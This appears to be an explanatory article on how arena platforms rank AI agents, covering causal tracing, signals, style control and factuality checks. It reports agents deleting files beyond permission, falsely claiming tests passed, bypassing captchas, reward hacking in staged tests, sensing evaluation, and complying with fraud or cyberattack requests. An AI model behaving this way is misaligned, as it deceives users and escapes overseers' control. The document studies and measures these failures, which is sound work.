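Much of what people do on a computer, such as email, banking or working with company files, requires an account, and few users would give two anonymous agents access to one. Computer Agent Arena removes tasks that need online accounts or payments, and leaves sites that require a login out of its prepared scenes. The paper's example task, sending a CV to a channel on the messaging service Slack, would seem to be excluded too, unless the desktop came with a test account.

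This makes the platform safer, but the ranking therefore gives little evidence of how agents handle the jobs where a mistake would do the most harm. In the University of Waterloo's *New platform helps evaluate AI for complex computer use*, Victor Zhong, one of the developers, says that models such as GPT-4 and Claude were far from being safe and effective computer assistants.

Test accounts on simulated sites would let researchers include payments and private messages, and would prevent two agents from both making a real booking. But they would lack the years of email in a real person's account.

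An agent can also get the right result in a way that the user or someone else would object to. An agent searching Expedia may find the price the user wanted by getting past a captcha meant to keep automated visitors out. Another agent may respect the block and switch to a different travel site, even though the user asked for Expedia. A voter who sees only the two prices can't tell how each agent got its price.

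Agents can take an unexpected route and still complete the task. In one OSWorld task, agents changed the background of a code editor by installing an extension. The benchmark's designers had not thought of this method and had marked the task as impossible. A human voter could have accepted the result.

Both platforms show voters the agents' steps as well as their answers, so voters can notice when an agent used a bad method. BrowserArena also collects labels for steps, but these record whether a step achieved the agent's goal, and a step that gets past a captcha counts as achieving it. Computer Agent Arena lets users label safety separately, but its ranking uses only the preference votes. An unsafe step therefore hurts an agent's ranking only if the voter notices it and decides that it matters more than the result.

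## Ranking agents from work sessions instead of paired votes

BrowserArena and Computer Agent Arena needed two finished runs for every vote, and neither collected enough votes to tell most of its agents apart. Arena's own leaderboard for agents, Agent Arena, opened on 4 June 2026 and ranks models from sessions in which a user works with a single agent, so it needs only one run.

### One session, one hidden model

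In its launch post, Arena (2026) said it made the change because agents' tasks were becoming more varied and complex, and it wanted an evaluation that would grow with them. Paired voting also becomes less practical as sessions get longer, and some Agent Mode sessions run to hundreds of turns, according to Arena's help page (2026).

When a user starts a session, Arena randomly picks a model as the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. That model normally stays for the whole session, and Arena doesn't reveal its name even after the user gives feedback. The user sets a task, corrects the agent when necessary and downloads the files. Arena then reads signals from the trace. For a bill-splitting page, the trace might show that two commands failed, the user wrote "the tip is wrong", and she later pressed the approve button.

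Arena uses a method it calls causal tracing. It reads outcomes from traces and uses the random assignment of models to estimate how much the choice of model affected those outcomes. If users picked their own models, professionals might give the hardest jobs to the most expensive one, which could then look worse than a cheap model used for easy jobs. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and jobs, so a lasting difference in outcomes should come from the models.

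### The treatment effect, with an invented example

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, which it publishes as "net improvement". This is the difference between the average outcome with one model and the average outcome with a model drawn from a fixed baseline. The baseline usually gives every model the same share. For model j, the effect can be written as:

τ(j) = E[Y(j)] − Σ q(k) × E[Y(k)]

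Here Y(j) is the outcome a session would have with model j, E is the average over all sessions, and q(k) is model k's share of the baseline. With m models, each share is 1/m. Nobody can observe how one session would have gone with every model, but because the draw is random, the sessions that model j received can represent all sessions.

Arena may draw some models more often than others, so the estimate has to correct for uneven shares. Each session i gets a weight wi, equal to its model's share of the baseline divided by the probability that Arena drew that model. The self-normalized estimator is then:

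estimate(j) = (average of Yi over model j's sessions) − (Σ wi × Yi) / (Σ wi)

Suppose Arena tests three models on one signal, whether the user confirmed that the task was done. It draws model A for 50% of sessions, B for 30% and C for 20%.

| Invented model | Sessions | Confirmed successes | Success rate | Weight per session | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0.67 | +10 points |
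| B | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.11 | 0 points |
| C | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.67 | −10 points |

Of the 1,000 sessions, 530 succeeded, but A's sessions are overrepresented in that 53%. After weighting, the successes total 200 + 167 + 133 = 500 out of 1,000 sessions, so the average model succeeds 50% of the time. Model A's success rate is 10 points higher, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

"Self-normalized" means the formula divides by the total weight of the sessions that took place rather than the number expected. If A was expected to get 500 sessions but by chance got 520, of which 312 succeeded, dividing by 520 gives the correct success rate of 60%, while dividing by 500 would give 62.4%.

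An effect doesn't measure how good the average model is, since a model can be 10 points above average whether the average is 20% or 80%. A model's effect also depends on its competitors, as Arena warns. If a fourth model with a 70% success rate joined the three above, the average would rise to 55% and A's effect would fall from +10 to +5 without any change in A.

Arena designed the method to also test other parts of an agent, such as tools, standing instructions and harnesses, by choosing each part independently at random. Only the orchestrator varied in the launch version, so the published effects apply to models inside Arena's own harness.

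### What people asked for in the launch data

The launch post covers a seven-day period with 160,480 tasks. Arena counted 128,244 sessions, and one session can contain several tasks. The largest categories were:

- Writing code: 17.5%
- Research and looking things up: 10.8%
- Planning and brainstorming: 10.6%
- Image and video work: 10.2%
- Creating documents: 9.1%
- Debugging code: 8.9%

Code writing and debugging made up only about a quarter of the tasks, so the overall ranking mostly reflects other kinds of work. In August, Arena added categories because developers choosing a model need to know which is best for their kind of work and what it costs.

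Agents used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions. They ran commands in 41.1% and searched the web in 27.1%. Over the week they made roughly 2 million tool calls, including about 936,000 commands, 550,000 file writes and 275,000 web searches. Users downloaded files from the workspace more than 50,000 times. In 8% of sessions, the model processed at least a million tokens in the final turn.

### What each signal counts

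Agent Arena started with five signals. Arena later changed the definitions of two, and its index of 18 November 2026 uses four.

| Signal | What Arena counts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion (earlier Confirmed Success) | The last approval or disapproval of each task | The user, with a button |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints during a task | Software that reads the user's messages |
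| Steerability | At first, whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction; since 30 September, every response that Arena can judge | The user's reaction |
| Bash Reliability (earlier Bash Recovery) | At first, how long the agent took to recover from a failed command; since 12 October, failures per command | Fixed rules at first, now a language model |
| Tool Hallucination (not in the November index) | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | The record of tool calls |

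Task Completion comes closest to measuring whether the job is done. Users can approve or disapprove at every turn, and only their final choice for a task counts, so an agent can recover from a bad start. But, like voters, users can miss faults or believe an agent's false claim to have tested its work.

Praise vs Complaint captures reactions from people who never use the buttons. "This is exactly what I needed" counts as praise, and "this is broken" counts as a complaint. With more than 160,000 tasks a week, software has to classify these messages, and it can mistake sarcasm for praise or a complaint about a website for one about the agent. The signal also depends on the manners of both the agent and the user, since a cheerful agent may get more thanks for the same file, and a satisfied user may download it and leave without commenting.

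Steerability at first measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent. The agent passed if the user accepted the fix and failed if the user rejected it or gave up. Suppose users correct model A 20 times in 100 responses and it fixes 18 of the mistakes, while they correct model B only four times in 100 and it fixes three. Under the old rule, A would score 90% and B 75%, though most people would rather work with B. Arena acknowledged the problem on 30 September and began to judge every response it could, including those that needed no correction. Repeated corrections still count more heavily against a model than a single correction that it resolves at once.

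The new Steerability score covers more than steerability, because a model can now score well by being right the first time. It also still rewards agents for giving in to users. Arena found in its launch data that agents sometimes sound firm when they disagree with a user but rarely stick to their position, a pattern it calls bluster. An agent that drops a correct objection may please the user and raise its score while making the work worse.

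Bash is a program that runs typed commands, and agents use it to install software, start programs and run tests. For its Bash Recovery metric, Arena counted how many more commands an agent needed after its own mistake before one succeeded, and added a penalty if the agent gave up. The metric was flawed because it gave no credit to sessions without errors and counted any successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one such as listing the files in a folder after failing to start an app.

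The fixed rules for detecting failures also flagged correct tests and searches that rightly found nothing, and they missed some failures inside chains of commands. On 12 October Arena replaced the rules with a language model that looks at each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error. The score became the number of failures per command. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted as a result.

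Counting failures per command can mislead because easy commands lower the rate. Two failures in 10 commands is 20%, but the same two in 40 commands is 5%, even if the extra 30 only list files. An agent that avoids difficult commands, such as running a full set of tests, may also look more reliable than one that checks its work. The language model that judges failures can also make mistakes. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Judging whether a command failed depends less on taste than choosing between two answers, but comparing the model's decisions with programmers' would still be useful.

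Tool Hallucination is easier to check because the harness has a list of the tools it offers. The signal also caught malformed calls, such as those with part of the model's reasoning in the tool-name field. Such errors waste time but don't always harm the result. At launch, Arena said it would retire signals as they lost relevance. That may be why this one is missing from the November index, since a signal stops being useful once nearly every model passes.

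Arena's help page lists the four current signals, but it uses the old description of Steerability and gives both an old and a new definition of Bash Reliability. The changelog is the better guide to these two because it records what changed and why. In the changelog, Arena also promised to publish past scores recalculated with the new definitions. Without those scores, a rise between August and November could be due to a better model or to the changed definitions.

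### The ranking on 22 November 2026

Arena's Coding Index of 22 November covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. The table shows the top eight entries, with their Task Completion scores and median cost per task. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
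| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | 1,298 | $13.43 |

Nobody voted between the models in these sessions, so the formula that converts a Bradley-Terry lead into a win rate doesn't apply to Fable 5.2's 107-point lead, even though the scores look similar.

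Fable 5.2 is 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5 on Task Completion, so its lead must come from the other three signals. A developer who mainly wants users to confirm that the job is done could reasonably choose Sonnet, which costs about a quarter as much per task.

Arena calculates costs from real sessions. A model with cheaper tokens can end up costing more than one with a higher listed price, because it may take more steps or need more corrections. However, the index does not factor in cost, and neither do the votes on Code Arena.

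More reasoning doesn't always help either. In the overall ranking of 13 August, Arena gave Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of 12.19% at its High setting and 11.95% at Max, although Max cost $3.31 per task and High cost $1.78. The 0.24-point difference is too small to show that High was better. With about 36,600 sessions per model, each model's margin of error on one signal would have been about half a point even if every session had produced a yes-or-no result.

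By late October the best net improvement on Arena's overall ranking was 20.35%, for Claude Opus 5.5 at Max. The increase since August doesn't measure how much agents improved, because Arena had redefined two signals in the meantime and the average model had changed.

### Does the model cause the difference?

Arena assigns models at random, so users cannot send their hardest work to a favourite model. If Arena compares all the sessions it assigned to each of two models during the same period, a clear difference in outcomes is good evidence that one model works better for Arena's users, on their tasks and in Arena's harness. Several features of the system weaken that comparison.

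When a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken, Arena may switch from the first assigned model to another so that the user can continue. This can distort the ranking. Suppose a model fails and is replaced in 100 of 1,000 sessions and completes the task in 540 of the other 900. Its true success rate is 54%. If the ranking drops the switched sessions, the rate rises to 60%. It also rises to 60% if the ranking keeps those sessions under the first model's name and the replacement completes the task in 60 of them. The rate is correct only if each switch counts as a failure, and the help page has no information on which rule Arena uses.

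Users can also leave without giving a verdict. If two models each succeed in 600 of 1,000 sessions, they can still get different approval rates. With the first, 20% of users press a button whether the work succeeded or failed, which gives 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals, or 60% approval. The second often ends by asking whether everything is all right, and 30% of its satisfied users press approve. It gets 180 approvals and the same 80 disapprovals, or 69% approval, so it appears 9 points better even though both models succeed equally often.

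Long tasks may make this worse. A user who goes to lunch during an hour-long task can't praise the agent, complain or press a button while away. An unhappy user can also abandon the session and start a new one with a different model. If unhappy users leave more often than happy ones, the remaining verdicts are too favourable, and the error is largest for the models that users abandon most often.

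A related problem arises when a signal covers only some sessions and the model influences which ones. The old Steerability score used only responses that followed a correction, and Bash Recovery used only sessions with an error. A strong model made mistakes mainly on very hard tasks, so its score came from harder situations than a weak model's. The random draw can't prevent this because the selection happens afterward. Arena's autumn revisions fixed much of this, but some of it remains in Bash Reliability, since one model may use the command line only when necessary and another may use it for everything. Comparing outcomes across all assigned sessions, including those without commands, would avoid the problem.

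Models also enter the ranking at different times. In June, users couldn't connect Agent Mode to GitHub or Gmail, and tasks have probably become more demanding since then. A model added in October has been tested only on the newer tasks. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. A stricter comparison would use only days when both models were available.

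The overall score also depends on how the signals are weighted, which no experiment can settle. Arena weights them equally. With five signals, the three that depend on users' reactions made up 60% of the score, and their share rose to 75% when Tool Hallucination was no longer included. These three also overlap, since a user who approves the work is likely to praise it and unlikely to correct it.

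Signals with equal weights can still affect the ranking unequally. Suppose models differ by at most 4 points on Task Completion but by up to 20 on Bash Reliability. If Arena averaged these differences without rescaling them, command-line errors could affect the ranking five times as much as finished tasks. Rescaling would solve this, but a difference in Bash Reliability that users hardly notice might then count as much as a large difference in completed work. The separate scores that Arena publishes for each signal are therefore more informative than the total.

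### The Alignment Index

An agent can satisfy its user and still do something the user never allowed. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced a second ranking, the Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. It tracks three kinds of failure:

- Unauthorized action: the agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions, for example by deleting old files when she only asked for a new page.
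- False attribution: the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, for example by writing "as you requested, I removed the login" when she had requested no such thing.
- Deceptive completion: the agent claims to have finished a task when it has not.

In its funding announcement the same day, Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*. Real sessions have an advantage over staged tests here, because an agent working on a real person's spreadsheet has fewer signs that it is being tested. The argument is sound, though Arena made it while announcing a $200 million investment.

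Traces also help reviewers check what an agent says it did. In BrowserArena, nobody checked whether DeepSeek-R1 had finished the tasks it reported as complete. With a full trace, a reviewer can look for the test that an agent claims to have run. Other claims are harder to check, such as whether an agent considered every page of a long document.

Arena's help page defines the three failures but does not explain how Arena detects them or how often its detection is wrong. Error rates matter a lot when the failures are rare. Suppose an agent deceives its user in 2% of sessions, and a detector catches 80% of these cases but also raises a false alarm in 2% of honest sessions. In 10,000 sessions it would flag 160 real cases and 196 false ones, so more than half of the flagged sessions would be honest. A model whose style triggered false alarms would look dishonest.

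*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of agents' transcripts, describes a more open procedure. The researchers built and validated a language-model judge that applies a written rubric to each transcript. The judge records whether a behaviour is present, whether the decision was close, and whether the case is severe. A case is severe if it is blatant, meaning the agent persisted or showed malicious intent, or if its consequences are serious, such as damage that is hard to reverse. The researchers took particular care to avoid falsely labelling cases as severe. Arena would make its index easier to trust by publishing the same kind of rubric, with figures for how often human reviewers agree with the results.

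The index also has too few sessions, about 3,300 per model, to clearly separate models with similar failure rates. If one model failed in 2% of its sessions and another in 2.5%, the margin of error on that 0.5-point difference would be about 0.7 points.

Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that newer generations do better. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. Opus 5.5 led Arena's overall ranking of agent effectiveness later that month, although it was not the best-behaved agent.

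Grok's high rank is surprising given its results in staged tests. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench, which measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. Grok had a cheating probability of 78% and Opus 5.5 had 11%, the lowest of all, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The AI safety startup Gray Swan tested reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 did this 50.9% of the time and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

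These results don't necessarily contradict Arena's. The staged tests offer the agent a way to cheat, while ordinary requests, such as for a travel plan, rarely come with an answer key. Grok may behave well in ordinary work and badly when a shortcut is available. But Arena's detector may also miss cheating that leaves little evidence in the trace, which would favour the models that hide it best. Researchers could check this by running the detector on the transcripts from the staged tests, where they already know which agents cheated. Until someone does, Opus 5.5's good results are more convincing than Grok's, because all three measures agree on them.

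### Dangerous requests in an offline sandbox

Arena based its first ranking of agent safety, published on 3 December 2026, on sandbox tests instead of live sessions. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes the method. Arena took 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The agents worked without internet access, and other models judged whether they had helped.

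On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash most often, at 44.2%. Averaged over the models, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. If every request had the same 15% chance on each attempt, about 56% would have succeeded at least once. Agents therefore tend to refuse some requests consistently and accept others repeatedly, so a developer could look for the kinds of request that agents accept.

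When an agent's first step was a tool call, it complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. An agent that has already decided to refuse has no reason to call a tool, so this does not prove that making an agent write first would make it safer. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action. Late refusals are riskier for agents than for chatbots because an agent may already have done something harmful, such as sending a message.

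凤凰网 reports that Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. The experiment has no live user who might rephrase a refused request or push back, but every model gets the same requests, and Arena can study dangerous ones without letting an agent carry them out on a real person's accounts.

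## What the votes measure

Most of the rankings described so far depend on how users reacted to a result. Users can prefer a result for several reasons, and a vote doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Four reasons for one vote

Suppose a user compares two bill-splitting pages and votes for the one on the left. She may have chosen it for any of these reasons:

- Correctness: it gets the sums right, even when one guest pays nothing.
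- Fit: it rounds each share to a whole euro, as she and her friends like, although other people would want exact amounts.
- Appearance: it has better colours and spacing.
- Convenience: it is a single file that she can send to her friends, while the other page needs several files.

One page is often better than the other in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skills that help a model on Arena's web-development ranking as anything needed to create an appealing app that works as the user intended. This description covers at least three of the four reasons.

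People who use the ranking may care only about correctness or only about appearance, but they all have to use the same score. A company that handles payments needs correct sums above all, while a designer making a mock-up for a client may care mostly about appearance.

### Why votes are worth having

The real tasks users bring differ a great deal from benchmark questions. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected requests to chatbots that can search the web. Only 19.3% were simple factual lookups, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or step-by-step guidance. Yet the best-known benchmarks for such systems consist entirely of factual questions with fixed answers.

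The person who votes is also the person who needs the result. Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the user knows the intent behind a request. An outside reviewer who reads "make a page for splitting bills" can't know that the user's friends always pay for wine separately.

New requests are also hard to train for in advance, though less so on WebDev Arena, where many users picked the same sample prompts.

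There is some direct evidence that voters notice substance. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in ordinary chats, with citations turned off so that voters couldn't tell which version had searched. The 544 battles were close to even, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without, and 245 ties. But on factual lookups, voters preferred the version with search by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.012). With eight kinds of request tested, one such result could still be luck. However, factual lookups also showed the clearest advantage for search when a model without search competed on the search platform, so the effect is probably real.

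### Why they can mislead

Many people ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the reply is right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this with deliberately flawed answers. Their judges, who included crowd workers and experts, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

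Programs give voters more evidence, because a broken button is easy to notice, but an agent may still claim to have done work it didn't do.

Votes and automatic tests disagreed on Copilot Arena and Computer Agent Arena, but they used different tasks as well as different methods of judging, so the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Researchers have learned more by measuring particular influences on the vote, starting with length and formatting.

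### Style control step by step

In August 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) addressed this with a correction called style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. Arena later added terms for position in the same way.

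For each battle, a program counts four features of both answers:

1. The length in tokens.
2. The number of headers.
3. The number of passages in bold.
4. The number of lists.

It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

z = normalize((count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B))

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Normalizing puts the four features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared.

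Finally, the program fits the models' strengths, β, and the effects of the style features, γ, from the same votes:

log-odds that A beats B = βA − βB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4

If the answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and only the models' strengths matter. The ranking uses only the β values, so it estimates how the models would compare if they wrote in the same style.

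LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of features:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer gains 0.249 in log-odds. Between two equal models, the longer answer would then get 56% of the votes, as if its model led by 43 rating points. The same increase in lists is equivalent to a lead of about 5 points. Lists seem to matter more when the fit leaves out length, but mostly because long answers tend to contain more lists.

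The correction moved some models a long way. LMSYS allowed ties in these rankings, so several models could share a place.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

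LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its rank across all prompts didn't change. The two small models did drop a long way, so their high ranks had been due in large part to long, heavily formatted answers.

A small coefficient can still matter for a model with an unusual style. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, and from 16th to 8th when it controlled only for formatting.

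*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. Rival platforms have also adopted style control. Scale AI, which sells training data, includes it in the ranking method described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

### Is style control applied to code?

LMSYS planned to extend style control to every category of the chat ranking, which includes chats about code. But Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 has no entry for applying style control to the WebDev leaderboard, which covers generated apps.

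The four features would make little sense there, because a voter looks at a running app and may never see how many lists or headers the model wrote in its explanation. A useful correction would have to measure features of the app itself, such as its colours, icons and animations. It would also have to separate decoration from design the user asked for, since someone who requests a portfolio site wants it to look good.

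Even for text, the effects of style on votes vary by setting. In August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard, because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently.

### When style is part of the quality

An answer may be longer because it explains more. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and more likely to be right. If voters choose it for the explanation, style control wrongly attributes part of their preference to length.

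Giving each model its own strength removes only some of this problem. The fit then accounts for the usual gap between two models, so it estimates the effect of length mainly from battles where their difference in length is unusual for that pair. But a model may write more on requests where it has more to contribute, and the fit would still count the benefit of that extra content as an effect of length. Arena acknowledges a similar weakness in the correction for tone, since better answers may also be more positive.

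A controlled experiment could better measure the effect of headings by showing some voters an answer with headings and others the same answer without them. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such randomized trials. These trials would measure how much headings affect votes, but not whether voters are right to like them. Headings make a long answer easier to use, so a reader in a hurry has good reason to prefer an answer that has them.

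Style control is most defensible as a check on the uncorrected ranking. A model that ranks high both with and without the correction is a safer choice than one that ranks high only without it. For a reader who wants short, plain answers, the corrected ranking is probably the better guide.

By 2026, Arena itself was arguing that rewarding style isn't incorrect, because a chatbot has to communicate well. It made this argument when announcing a ranking that includes factual accuracy. Arena was more concerned that a stylish answer may hide errors. If so, the best remedy is to check answers for errors.

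### Citations that don't support the claim

Search Arena is useful for studying this worry because answers based on a web search cite sources that a reader could check. The platform opened in March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena for battles between models that can search the web. In seven weeks, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

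When features of the answers were added to the Bradley-Terry model, much as in style control, longer answers had an advantage, with a coefficient of 0.334. That coefficient was less than half as large for factual lookups. Users evidently want short answers to short questions, so part of the preference for length is sensible. Answers with more citations also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209.

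The researchers then checked the citations. They took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request, and used a language model to split every answer into separate claims. For each claim with a citation, the program fetched the cited page and classified it as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim.

Users apparently gave credit for a citation even when the page behind it was irrelevant to the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If these features are scaled like those in style control, an answer with one standard deviation more citations of either kind would get about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

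Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits, such as covering more of the question. The "irrelevant" label also includes citations to pages on a related topic and citations for claims that go only slightly beyond the source, which even a careful reader might accept. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would give stronger evidence.

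An agent's final report poses a similar risk. A line such as "all 14 tests passed" makes the work look reliable, just as a citation would, and few users will run the tests again. It is not yet known how much such lines affect votes on coding agents, but researchers could test this by removing them from some reports.

### Arena's check on facts

On 14 July 2026 Arena added an optional adjustment for factual accuracy to its text and search leaderboards. It works as follows:

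1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. A program extracts the individual claims from both answers and keeps those that are objective and possible to check on the web. "The current president is doing a good job" doesn't qualify, but a claim about the president's age does.
3. AI agents search the web and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
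4. The program averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the "factuality battle", and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. Arena fits one set of scores to the human votes and the factuality battles together.

The fit minimizes a weighted sum of two errors, plus a small penalty that keeps the scores stable:

total error = (1 − w) × error on human votes + w × error on factuality battles

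Arena sets w at 25%. If only one answer contains claims the program can check, that answer ties when the claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model can therefore avoid losing on factuality by saying nothing, but it would then lose the human votes.

Averaging favours cautious answers, because an answer with two true claims scores higher than one with nine true claims and one false one, even though the longer answer gives the reader more correct information. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful, and gives this as a reason for keeping the weight well below 100%.

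Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary chats, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would have at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in answers to harder questions, so the real share may be lower, but voters must often have chosen between answers that contained mistakes.

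As the weight on facts increases, the scores of most top models fall. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fall sharply. Arena found that Claude models were generally better liked, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

Across all models, accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation. This is the clearest evidence that votes on chat answers mostly measure something other than factual accuracy. But the adjustment has a weakness, since it relies on AI agents to decide what is true and on the web to contain the answer.

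This adjustment doesn't yet help people who use the rankings for code, because Arena introduced it only for text and search, and it covers only facts that a program can look up. Arena gives "I ran all tests and they passed" as an example of a false statement the adjustment doesn't cover, because its truth depends on what happened in the session. For programs, a comparable adjustment would combine votes with the results of automatic tests on the same apps.

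### Do experts agree with the voters?

Another way to check votes is to ask experts to judge the same battles. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with a public set of 10,501 battles from WebDev Arena. They removed unclear requests and apps that didn't run, then had two experts judge 100 of the remaining battles by using both apps in each.

They also tried giving experts a checklist for each request. Each checklist has branches for what the user intended, the static page, and how the page behaves when someone uses it. Each branch ends in yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested the checklists on 50 battles.

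| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the original voters | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Experts with each other | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts with each other, using a checklist written by people | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Experts with each other, using a checklist written by a language model | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Much of the disagreement between the experts and the voters is about when to call a tie, as it was on BrowserArena. When both picked a winner, they agreed in about three of every four battles, compared with the half expected by chance.

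The experts' agreement with each other allows a rough estimate of how often the voters were right. If every battle has a better app and people make mistakes independently, two experts who agree 91.3% of the time each pick the better app about 95% of the time, and voters who agree with the experts 77.4% of the time pick it about 80% of the time. With at most 100 battles, the margin of error on the agreement between experts and voters is at least 8 percentage points.

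If voters' mistakes were random, they would shrink the gaps between models' scores but keep the models in the same order. For example, if voters chose the worse app 20% of the time, a model with the better app in 70% of battles would win only 62% of the votes, and its lead would appear as 85 points instead of 147. Mistakes that favour a particular style are worse, because they can move a weaker model above a stronger one.

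The agreement might have been higher on a full set of battles, because Li and colleagues removed apps that failed to start or showed a blank page, and these are the easiest losers to spot. But the battles come from early WebDev Arena, where every app fitted in one file. Agreement might be lower on larger projects, where voters can miss more.

When voters disagreed with the experts, the voters may have been right, because some of them knew things the experts didn't, such as what they wanted the app for. Checklists raised agreement between experts from 65% to 92% with ties included, but only from 91.3% to 95.5% without ties, so they mainly helped experts decide when two apps were equally good. Higher agreement doesn't show that the experts were right, because people who follow the same checklist tend to agree even if it leaves out something the user cared about.

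Search answers seem harder to judge than apps. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts review 100 votes from Search Arena, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. This may be because people can tell more easily whether an app works than whether an answer is true, although the two studies chose their samples differently.

Li and colleagues also tested AI judges on 654 battles that experts had labelled using checklists. When comparing two apps, the best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the labels 70.3% of the time, against 84.6% for a human judge. Agreement was lower, at 60.6%, for an AI agent that could click through the apps. Judges that only read the code gave credit for features that didn't work. The agent sometimes failed to operate working features. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

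### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's rankings reflect the preferences of its users, but Arena has more information about their requests than about the users themselves. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, sorts requests into 23 fields of work, and a request can belong to several. About 28% of requests concerned software and IT, 25% writing and language, and 17% the sciences.

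LMArena also labels 5.5% of requests as "expert". A language model assigns both kinds of label by reading the request alone, so the expert label reflects the subject of the request more than the voter's expertise. For example, one request with this label asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and how it helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The topic is advanced, but the question could easily come from a student who is new to the theorem and couldn't spot a mistake in the proof.

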